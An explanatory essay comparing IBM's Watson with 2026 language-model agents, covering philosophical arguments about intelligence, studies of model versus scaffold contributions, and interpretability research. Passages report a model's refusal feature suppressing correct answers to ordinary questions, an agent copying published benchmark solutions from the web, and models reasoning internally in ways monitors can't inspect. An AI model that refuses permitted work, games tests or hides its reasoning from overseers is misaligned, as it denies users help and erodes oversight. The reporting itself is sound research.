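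Watson's betting is a good example of what Turing meant. During practice games, Watson started betting huge amounts on Daily Doubles. According to PBS, Ferrucci explained that the betting software had found that this strategy gave the best chance of winning over many games. He was unhappy with the risk in any one game and had the team adjust the strategy. The team had specified a goal without telling Watson to make huge bets, and the strategy followed from that goal and the rules of play.

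Surprise is poor evidence of intelligence, though. Ferrucci added that a few of Watson's odd bets came from ordinary bugs, and the Toronto answer surprised IBM's developers too. Turing's reply shows that people can write a program without knowing everything it will do, but we need some other reason to call what it does intelligent.

### The work of building Watson

The AI researcher François Chollet offers a better argument for crediting the builders in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019). When a person plays chess well, we can infer some general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess. The same inference fails for a program, since its developers can buy almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. In a simplified form, the contribution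 of one task is

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how much the test requires beyond what the system's preparation covers. The full measure averages over many tasks and also counts the level of skill the system reaches. If two systems do equally well on an equally difficult test, but one needed twice as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that system gets half as much credit for the task as the other.

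Nobody can calculate this ratio for Watson, because Chollet defines its terms by the lengths of the shortest programs that would perform certain tasks, and no general method can find those lengths. But the denominator was clearly large, since Watson had half a million lines of code, 59 gigabytes of text and about 25,000 training questions.

On Chollet's view, a skill is a product of intelligence, and we should look for the intelligence in the process that produced the skill. People carried out most of the process that produced Watson's skill. Ferrucci recruited about a dozen scientists, and the team, which eventually grew to 25, worked on the project for almost four years.

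Many of the builders' ideas came from studying Watson's mistakes. One clue, in the category "NY Times Headlines", asked what had ended in 1918 with a headline that deserved an exclamation point. An early version of Watson answered "a sentence", which can also end with an exclamation point. The right answer was World War I. The team responded with several improvements, including one that gave more weight to information about time. To make that change, somebody had to understand the clue, see that "1918" was the useful word and recognise that other clues would raise the same problem.

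Another scientist thought of sorting the test questions by date, and found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002. That was when the show started making its clues more entertaining, which probably also made them quirkier. Watson had no component that could have made this discovery. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, David Ferrucci recalled that the team approached puns by asking themselves how puns work.

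A program also did some of the learning, since the final merger's weights came from training. The first TREC experiment can't show how much Watson could have adapted without its builders, because the team changed the components as well as the training questions.

The builders did most of the learning, but they did not answer the questions. None of them needed to know which country has Sunan International Airport, and they could not help Watson during the match. Their skill was in building and repairing a question-answering system. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions, but Watson differed from both the machine and the radio.

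| System | Does a person hear the question? | Has a person already thought of the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way radio | Yes | No, the person thinks of it on hearing the question |
| Block's machine | No | Yes |
| Watson, on a new clue | No | Usually not as a reply to that clue |

The argument that the intelligence belonged to Watson's builders therefore works if intelligence means learning to do new things, but it is much weaker if it means answering hard questions, because the finished system could do that without them.

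### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle thought that Watson had no understanding. He considered the program ingenious, but argued in a February 2011 Wall Street Journal article, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", that it had not understood the questions or its own answers and did not know it was playing a game. Another philosopher, Alva Noë, took a similar view. Outside the Beltway's *More on Watson* quotes him as saying that Watson understands what it is doing no better than an ant understands "the public health risks of decomposition".

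Searle based his conclusion on a thought experiment he had published three decades earlier in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). He imagines that he is locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass him more Chinese symbols. The rules identify symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are questions, or that the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer running the same program would do, yet he understands no Chinese.

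Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols without using the symbols' meanings.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about an election is about something in the world.
3. Manipulating symbols is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough, by itself, to have a mind.

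The room is meant to support the third step, and a similar example works for Watson. Suppose someone replaced every word in the corpus, the programs and the clue about Nixon with its own code number. Watson would work as before, except on rhymes and spelling, which depend on letters. The logical-form scorer would still match the two graphs, and Watson would output the number for Nixon. A person could carry out these steps without learning that any of the numbers stood for a president.

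Searle argued only against the claim that the right program is sufficient for a mind, whatever runs it. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does, and he left open whether something made of other materials could think. To conclude that Watson understood nothing, we therefore need a further premise, that nothing about Watson besides its program gave it understanding. This premise is easy to accept, since few people would look for understanding in IBM's servers apart from the software.

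Many critics reject the third step, or deny that it applies to a running computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers: a recipe is just symbols, symbols are not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be sufficient for making a cake. The parody shows that a running program, as a physical process, may have properties that the written program lacks, but it doesn't show that understanding is one of them.

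### Could the whole room understand?

According to the most common objection, the systems reply, the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, his notes and the stored symbols. The system as a whole may understand Chinese. Paul and Patricia Churchland similarly pointed out that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

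Searle answered that the man could memorise everything. For Watson, he would have to memorise all of its code and corpus, then do every calculation in his head. He could leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several responses. Jack Copeland argues that something inside a person may do what the person can't. Parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if we have never studied mathematics. David Cole and Block think the memorised program would be more like a second person in the same head. If someone asked it in Chinese, "How tall are you?", the answer would not describe Searle. John Haugeland adds that Searle only carries out the steps that produce this other mind, so his own failure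 to understand is irrelevant. Margaret Boden thinks Searle makes a category mistake like the one Ryle described, because people understand English and their brains only make this possible.

Searle had considered the idea of two subsystems in one man and thought it made his critics' case worse. He argued that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one meaningless shape follows another. He also accused his critics of begging the question, since their only reason for saying that the system understands is that it gives the right answers.

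The critics are right that we can't infer what a whole lacks from what one part lacks. None of Watson's components could answer a *Jeopardy!* clue, but Watson could. This also weakens the memorisation argument, because putting all the parts inside one person doesn't give that person every ability the parts have together. The systems reply removes one argument against understanding, but Searle is right that it provides no positive evidence of understanding.

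Watson would be a weak example for the defenders anyway. Cole's argument depends on a rich conversation in which a distinct person seems to be answering, but Watson gave short answers to quiz clues. When a viewer asked PBS how Watson would answer simple common-sense questions, such as which of talking, kissing, walking and eating doesn't involve the mouth, Ferrucci wasn't sure what it would say.

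Some of Searle's opponents agree with him about Watson. Supporters of the robot reply think that a computer could understand words if cameras and moving limbs connected it to the things the words refer to. Watson had no such connections, and IBM left out speech recognition too. Searle answered the robot reply by saying that a camera would only supply more symbols. Roger Schank wrote the story-reading programs that Searle originally attacked, but by 2015 he too held that Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

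Other critics distrust our intuition about the room because the room works so slowly. Watson needed at least 20 minutes on average to answer a clue on a single processor. If the processor carried out a billion steps a second, each answer would take 1.2 trillion steps. A person doing one step a second, without a break, would need about 38,000 years.

The Churchlands compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. The analogy is a good reason to be careful with the intuition that Searle's room understands nothing, though it doesn't establish that a faster room would understand.

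### Dividing a clever job into stupid ones

In 1714, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz made an argument similar to Searle's. He imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts.

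Daniel Dennett drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Brainstorms* (1978), he considered explanations that assign a mental ability to a homunculus, an imaginary little person inside the head. Such an explanation fails, as Minsky said of his agents, if the homunculus already has that ability. But it can work if we divide the ability among several homunculi that each need less intelligence than the whole, and keep dividing their jobs until each is simple enough for a machine to do, so that no intelligence remains unexplained.

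Watson's treatment of the Nixon clue divides up in this way:

1. Answer the clue about the presidential pardon.
2. Decide whether the evidence favours Nixon or Ford.
3. Check whether a passage gives Nixon the same grammatical role that "He" has in the clue.
4. Check whether two edges in a graph have the same label.
5. Check whether two stored numbers are equal.

A person would need to know some English and some history to do the first job, but would need neither for the last. If a component had needed to understand the clue to do its work, the explanation would have been incomplete at that point. On Dennett's view, then, we should expect to find no intelligent part once we have fully explained an intelligent system.

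But we should expect an unintelligent system to divide into simple jobs too. Block's machine, for example, divides into jobs such as comparing two sentences and choosing an item from a list. Dennett's argument therefore shows that Watson could have been intelligent even if none of its parts were, but it doesn't show that Watson was intelligent. To decide that, we have to look at what the whole system could do.

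Dennett also thought that speed was essential to practical intelligence, because a creature that takes too long to understand a changing situation may not survive. Ferrucci told PBS that Watson could run on one processor core, on 500 or on several thousand. With the same programs and data, and enough time, it should give the same answers on any of them. If Dennett is right, some of Watson's practical intelligence still depended on how many processors it had. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett and argues that even an extremely slow system can think.

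### What Ferrucci meant by understanding

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Ferrucci said the project had succeeded at its goal of answering questions on any topic. He added that Watson had not succeeded at understanding natural language, but that this "was not the goal".

This choice affected how Ferrucci ran the project. He turned down people who wanted to join the team to study how humans answer questions. One researcher told him that they would need the equivalent of Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, for question answering. Ferrucci replied that if the project needed a discovery like that, it would fail. He was counting on existing methods and a good way of integrating them.

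He also thought Watson used grammar but did not interpret a text in terms of what motivates people, what causes an event or where things are in time and space. That claim is slightly too strong, since some of Watson's scorers compared dates and places. But those scorers could rule out Thoreau as a tax collector in 1594 without representing what a tax collector does or why someone would take the job.

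Searle and Ferrucci therefore agreed that Watson did not understand language, but for different reasons. Ferrucci meant that Watson's design lacked certain abilities, which a later program might have. He doubted that biological systems can process information in some way that silicon can't. Searle thought that no program could produce understanding by itself, whatever abilities it had. Ferrucci's statement is good evidence about Watson's design, but it doesn't support Searle's argument.

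Ferrucci was surprised by how much Ken Jennings's description of his own play sounded like Watson. Jennings seemed to pick a few cues out of the clue and search his memory for something that fitted, without much reasoning. People's accounts of their own thinking are often unreliable, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it is right, a champion's analysis during the few seconds of a clue is shallow too. But unlike Watson, Jennings could afterwards explain what a pardon is and why Ford's was controversial.

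### Facts about Watson and the word "intelligence"

More experiments could settle the facts behind several of these disagreements. IBM could have counted how often Watson's answer came from a single passage that already stated it, and how often it required several, to see how much of its performance was repetition. It could have kept the code fixed and measured how much Watson improved from training alone, to see how much it could learn without its builders. It could also have tested how far Watson's abilities extended beyond quiz clues by asking it why Ford pardoned Nixon.

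People who accept all those results can still disagree about what "intelligence" means. Chollet uses it to mean efficient learning, and in that sense most of the intelligence in the project was the team's. Ferrucci distinguished two other senses on the Lex Fridman Podcast. One is the ability to predict correctly, which he was willing to call intelligence even in a "savant" who can't explain the predictions. The other requires an explanation that people can follow and judge. Watson was good at predicting correct answers but did very little to explain them in this way.

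Choosing a definition of intelligence is partly a choice about how to use a word, but some definitions are more useful than others for a given purpose. Accuracy and confidence are useful for predicting which contestant will win a quiz, while Chollet's definition is better for judging whether a system can take on a new job with little help.

The dispute over Searle is harder to classify. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle was only exploring how English speakers use the word "understand", and that nothing scientific depends on it. Searle insisted that some cases are clear even if others are borderline, and that the computer's understanding is "zero" rather than partial. In his later work he linked understanding closely to consciousness. If he was right, whether Watson understood a clue depends partly on whether it had any conscious experience, which can't be determined from its accuracy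 or an ablation.

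## Where is the ability in systems built around a language model?

Most AI systems of 2026 rely mainly on one component, a language model. In recent experiments on programming tasks, changing the model usually changed the results more than changing the software around it. That software can still affect the results greatly, but it may improve them with one model and worsen them with another.

### One model in place of many analysers

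An agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop. The software around it, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness, sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a command line. The model outputs a request to use a tool. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit.

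| Job | In Watson | In a typical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what the question asks | Parser and hand-written patterns | Language model |
| Searching | Programs that build and run queries | The model writes the query and the scaffold runs it |
| Storing facts | Corpus and databases | The model's weights, plus anything the tools retrieve |
| Judging evidence | 50 evidence scorers | Language model |
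| Combining evidence | Final merger | Language model |
| Choosing the next step | Mostly a fixed order of stages | The model, within limits that the scaffold sets |
| Keeping earlier results | A common format for scores | The scaffold, which stores or shortens the text so far |

The scaffold can be very small. For programming tasks, researchers often use one called mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Its developers advertise it as a 100-line agent, whereas Watson had more than 500,000 lines of Java. The comparison leaves out the model's billions of learned weights, which do much of what IBM's programmers had to code by hand.

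*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) argued that people were paying too much attention to models alone, and that the best results increasingly came from what it called compound AI systems. The version that AIhub republished defines these as systems with multiple interacting components, such as several calls to models, search programs or other tools. By that definition, Watson was a compound system, and so is any agent that uses tools. Such systems did become common, as the paper predicted. But the definition covers both systems whose parts contribute about equally and systems in which one part does nearly everything, so researchers still had to measure how much each part contributed.

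### Changing the model and the scaffold separately

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. For some benchmarks, the team compared a scaffold built for that kind of task with a generalist scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark.

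The specialist scaffolds did better than the generalist scaffold with the same model in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a test of repairing software. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On a web-browsing test with two specialist scaffolds, Anthropic's Claude models did better with one and OpenAI's models with the other, so models and scaffolds interacted, much as Watson's scorers did.

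Kapoor and colleagues argue that scaffolds create drastic differences in cost. They compare two web agents whose accuracy differed by only two percentage points, although one cost $1,577 to test and the other $171. However, the more expensive agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and the cheaper one used GPT-5, so the model may account for some of the difference in cost.

#### Would the ranking survive a different scaffold?

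Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger set of results from the same leaderboard. They asked whether a ranking would hold up if somebody repeated the test with other tasks and other scaffolds. In slightly simplified notation, their measure for a ranking of models is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(ts)),

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T measures how much the models' relative standing changes from task to task, S how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and E the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(ts) but leaves S/s as it was.

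Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark. For rankings of the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The lowest figure was for the web-browsing test, and unlimited similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153. A leaderboard can therefore show quite reliably which agent is best while giving little information about which model is best.

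These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Reliability also falls when the models are close in ability, however good the test is. Hardy and colleagues found signs that scaffolds affected which tasks an agent solved more than how many it solved. They estimated an 84 percent probability that task-specific differences were larger between scaffolds than between models.

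#### Comparing a new scaffold with a second attempt

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next even when nothing has changed. Researchers who try each combination of model and scaffold only once may mistake this variation for an effect of the scaffold. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore repeated many of their runs. They tested seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each repair.

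Running the same agent twice on the 45 hardest tasks changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of them. Changing the scaffold also changed 13 percent, and changing the model changed 26 percent. The weakest model solved between 10 and 15 tasks depending on the scaffold and the run, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was detectably better than another.

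The averages hide some real effects. On 445 other tasks from the same collection, changing the scaffold had opposite effects on two of the models. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in this table are averages of two runs.

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Change with OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | −9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.6% | +1.8 points |
| DeepSeek's lead | 2.5 points | 13.5 points | |

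The DeepSeek model's lead is 2.5 points in one scaffold and 13.5 in the other, and neither is the correct size of its advantage. The most likely cause of the difference is that Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response exceeds a length limit, but OpenCode does not. With the Qwen model, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and all but one failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit for the affected tasks, the number of successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could still be chance.

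They also tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools and, separately, without the command line. Each removal changed the number of hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved by at most one. The tools evidently overlap, as Watson's scorers did, since a model without a file editor can change a file from the command line. But IBM's engineers had to retrain Watson's final merger whenever they removed a scorer, while Claude Opus 5 could switch to another tool without retraining. The flexibility therefore came from the model rather than from engineers and their training runs.

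#### How much of the variation belongs to each part?

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks.

| Share of tasks solved | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

They then estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation between success and failure. The choice of task accounted for 31.7 percent, the model for 2.65 percent, the scaffold for 0.29 percent and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36 percent. The other 65 percent came from how a particular attempt at a particular task went. The model explained about nine times as much of the variation as the scaffold.

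Lewontin's objection to dividing up variation applies to these figures. Three models of equal ability would account for none of the variation, although no agent can solve anything without a model. The scores are also close to the maximum, and a scaffold can add at most four points to an agent that already solves 96 percent. On the 51 hardest tasks, where scores had more room to improve, Inkling solved 21 in one scaffold and 32 in another. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in all three scaffolds.

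Averages can hide large effects of the scaffold, even for a single model. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested models on private tasks they were unlikely to have seen in training. With one of Anthropic's Opus models, Anthropic's own scaffold did 9.0 points worse than a neutral one on 61 software repairs but 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. The average difference, weighted by number of tasks, is about −1.2 points, which looks like almost no effect. The contest result is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 44.7 points.

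Scaffolds have a clearer effect on cost than on success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a fortyfold difference in the amount of text the models processed, while success differed by at most 8 points. Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but under 10 percent more with another.

The 2026 studies found that the scaffold mattered less than the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had found in 2025. The models had improved in the meantime, but the studies also compared different things. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared specialist scaffolds with a generalist one on several kinds of work, while most of the later studies compared general-purpose coding scaffolds with one another. A scaffold with special tools for reproducing a scientific paper may still help a great deal.

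#### When the scaffold matters most

A scaffold helps most when it makes up for something the model can't do. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied planning, tools and the handling of long texts within one scaffold. According to Liu and Han, it found that capable models did as well with only a command line. They also cite an experiment with a small model that could process only about 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Managing that space better nearly doubled the model's score.

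A badly connected scaffold can also hide most of a model's ability. In another study that Liu and Han describe, one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. Like Watson's search stage, the connection was necessary for the ability to have any effect, but the difference in scores doesn't mean that three quarters of the agent's programming skill lay in the connecting code.

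The boundary between model and scaffold isn't fixed either. When developers train a model further on records of agents working in one scaffold, the model learns habits that suit that scaffold, so part of the skill of using it is then in the model's weights. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost as much as 29 points when the researchers moved them to a different scaffold.

Some of an agent's apparent ability may come from outside both parts. In an early version of Dan and colleagues' test, a leading model had internet access and copied published solutions word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the website that held those solutions blocked, the model solved only 237 of the 351 tasks, so about a third of these successes had depended on finding other people's work. IBM never made the equivalent measurement of how many of Watson's answers repeated a sentence that already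 stated them.

### Credit when one part dominates

Suppose a language model solves 60 of 100 tasks with the simplest scaffold and 70 with an elaborate one, and no scaffold solves any without a model. If the simple scaffold counts as part of the model, the elaborate one adds 10 tasks when it is added after the model and none when it is added before. Its Shapley value is the average of its contributions over the two orders, which is 5 tasks, and the model gets the other 65.

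Watson's search and its later stages got equal shares of the credit. A language model gets most of the credit because it can do much of the work with only a simple scaffold, but this depends on counting that scaffold as part of the model. Without a scaffold, the model could not open a file and would score zero on software repairs. If all scaffolding counts as a separate part, the model and the scaffolding get 35 each. The choice matters less for trivia questions, which a model can answer from its learned weights without tools.

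*Who's the MVP?* (2025) applies Shapley values to an agent divided into modules for planning, reasoning, carrying out actions and reflecting on the results. Four modules have only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so researchers can test all of them, which would have been impossible with Watson's 50 scorers. The paper reports that combining modules with high Shapley values led to predictable gains.

Researchers using this method have to decide what replaces a missing module, because an agent that can't act would fail every task. If the replacement is a weak module, the Shapley value measures the improvement over that module. If the same language model runs all four modules, a high value for planning may reflect the model's planning ability, the quality of the planning instructions, or both. Dividing an agent by function therefore doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

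Calculating Shapley values normally requires many runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a method that needs the record of only one. The method identifies the pieces of the final output that earned points and works out which agents' contributions supported each piece. The paper proves that the result equals the ordinary Shapley value under standard conditions. But a language model judges which contributions supported which pieces, so a wrong judgement would credit the wrong agent.

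Another proposal, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), uses Shapley values to train agents that work together. Choices made in calculating those values, such as counting one agent as two, would then change what the agents learn as well as their shares of the credit.

### Finding the part that failed

Engineers often find it more useful to know which component caused a failure than which one deserves credit for a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure records from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together. Each record was labelled with the agent responsible and the step at which the decisive error occurred. They then tested three automatic methods for identifying the agent and the step. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step, and some methods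 did worse than random guessing.

The models in that test included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which are now far behind the best, so newer models might do better. But finding an agent's errors is also harder than finding Watson's. IBM's developers could see which scores had changed between two versions of the system. An agent's record is mostly text, and each step depends on earlier ones. If an agent misreads a file at step 3 and fails to notice at step 10, a correction at either step might have prevented the failure.

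Sometimes components fail together even though neither is wrong on its own. Kapoor and colleagues found that one benchmark instructed agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold instructed them to return an answer in every case and mark failures in a separate field. Some models followed the scaffold, and the benchmark counted their explanations as wrong answers.

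### Predicting how an agent will perform

IBM had no theory for deciding how many scorers to build. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tries to provide a similar theory for agents. It tested 260 configurations on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some used one agent, and others used several that worked independently, reported to a coordinator, communicated with one another, or combined the last two arrangements. The researchers kept the tools, prompts and amount of computation the same to isolate the effect of the arrangement.

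Average performance rose with the general ability of the language model under all five arrangements. But using several agents helped only when their form of coordination suited the task, and an unsuitable form made performance worse. The researchers used these results to build a statistical model that predicts performance from the language model's ability, the type of coordination and measurable features of the task.

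*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked at a related question, how the amount of text that agents process changes with their number. In its tests of application development, the amount per agent was lowest with about eight agents. A simple calculation shows how such a minimum can arise. Suppose a job needs W tokens of work, which n agents share equally, and each agent spends c tokens communicating with every other agent. Each agent then uses

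W/n + c(n − 1)

tokens, which is lowest when n = √(W/c). If W is 64 times c, the best number is eight.

Total token use is W + cn(n − 1), which rises with every agent added. With W = 64 and c = 1, one agent uses 64 tokens and eight use 120 altogether. The team of eight, which has the lowest use per agent, therefore uses more tokens in total than a single agent, though it may finish sooner. The per-agent minimum at eight also doesn't show how many agents would do the job best.

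An agent's performance is harder to predict from separate tests of its parts than Watson's would have been, because Watson's scorers didn't affect one another. An agent's first search result influences what it requests from the next tool. Saved tool outputs would no longer apply once the model made a different request.

Chance also makes scaffolds harder to compare. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points between two scaffolds only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. IBM's tests on a few thousand clues could usually detect a difference of half a point. Many published comparisons of scaffolds are therefore too small to detect gains of the size that led IBM to keep a scorer.

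### Looking inside the model

Saying that an agent's ability is mostly in its language model is what Bechtel and Richardson call direct localization, and it doesn't explain how the model works. Watson's engineers built its 50 scorers for known purposes. By contrast, a language model's developers design its general structure, but training sets the weights, and nobody decides what the resulting parts do. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of Anthropic's interpretability team, calls it a surprising fact that nobody really knows how these models work internally.

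Researchers can nevertheless trace some behaviours. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to certain multiple-choice questions. The model answered all 129 questions correctly when they stood alone. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about the same as guessing between two choices.

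Features are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to particular concepts. Features that respond to signs of harm combined with one related to refusal, and together they kept some attention heads from picking up the right answer. Weakening the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 percent, a far larger effect than any single scorer had in Watson.

However, that result doesn't show where in the network to find the knowledge needed to answer the questions. The refusal feature interfered with an ability that other parts of the network supplied. Gregory's warning about the radio applies in reverse, since an ability that returns when a part is weakened need not be located in that part.

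Another method, the Jacobian lens, is meant to identify which concepts are present partway through a language model. The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes numbers to the next. The lens estimates how small changes in one layer's numbers would affect the output, averages this over many texts and uses the result to translate the layer's activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the method by grouping similar patterns of activity and discarding the groups that gave poor translations. Their version more reliably revealed intermediate results that the model used in its reasoning.

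If a model is asked for the capital of the country that Kwasniewski led, for example, a successful reading of its internal activity might show "Poland" before the model produces "Warsaw". Watson's engineers could have found this kind of intermediate step in a log. But a concept can be present in the activity without affecting the answer. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes, as Goel and colleagues did.

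#### Experts that aren't experts in a subject

Some language models are themselves divided into parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a routing network sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation because most experts are idle for any one token. The name suggests that each expert might specialize in a subject, such as history or biology.

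Jiang and colleagues looked for this division in Mixtral, a model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023. Each of its layers had eight experts and used two for each token. "Mixtral of Experts" (2024) reported no obvious connection between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. The routing followed the form of the text more closely. Indentation in code, for instance, often went to the same experts. Other models may divide the work differently, but a separate part of a network does not necessarily have a job people would recognise.

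#### Tracing an answer to the training text

IBM measured the value of a source by removing it and running Watson again. To do the same with a language model, researchers would have to retrain it without the source, and repeating this for every document would take too much computation. They therefore estimate the result. One method, called influence functions, starts from the trained model and estimates how its weights would change if one document counted slightly more in training, and how that would change the probability of a given answer.

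In a 2023 study at Anthropic, Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much individual training texts affected the answers of models with up to 52 billion weights. A small fraction of the texts had most of the influence on an answer, but that fraction still contained many texts, each with only a slight effect. The influential texts tended to share ideas with the answer in larger models, but often shared only words with it in smaller ones. Such an answer has no single source like the sentence about Ford and Nixon in Watson's corpus.

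OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes a simpler approach by searching a model's training text for passages that match the model's output word for word. A match can show that somebody had already written a sentence, which is relevant to Block's question of whether a machine is echoing people. But the same fact may appear in thousands of other passages, so a match can't show that the model needed that one.

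#### What the interpretability teams gave up

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain entire networks by breaking them into understandable components and describing how they interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from this aim. One reason is that current safety work needs interpretability, for instance to investigate why models have behaved in unwanted ways. The team now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind.

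Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and reports more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools in some of its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They can help investigators see what a model was representing when it did something unwanted. They don't require a full list of the network's parts, which the kind of accounting that IBM attempted for Watson would need.

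Another reason for the shift is a concern that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. When an agent writes down each step, the scaffold's record contains many of the intermediate results, and people can check them one by one. If the model does the same steps internally, the agent may perform just as well but leave much less to inspect.
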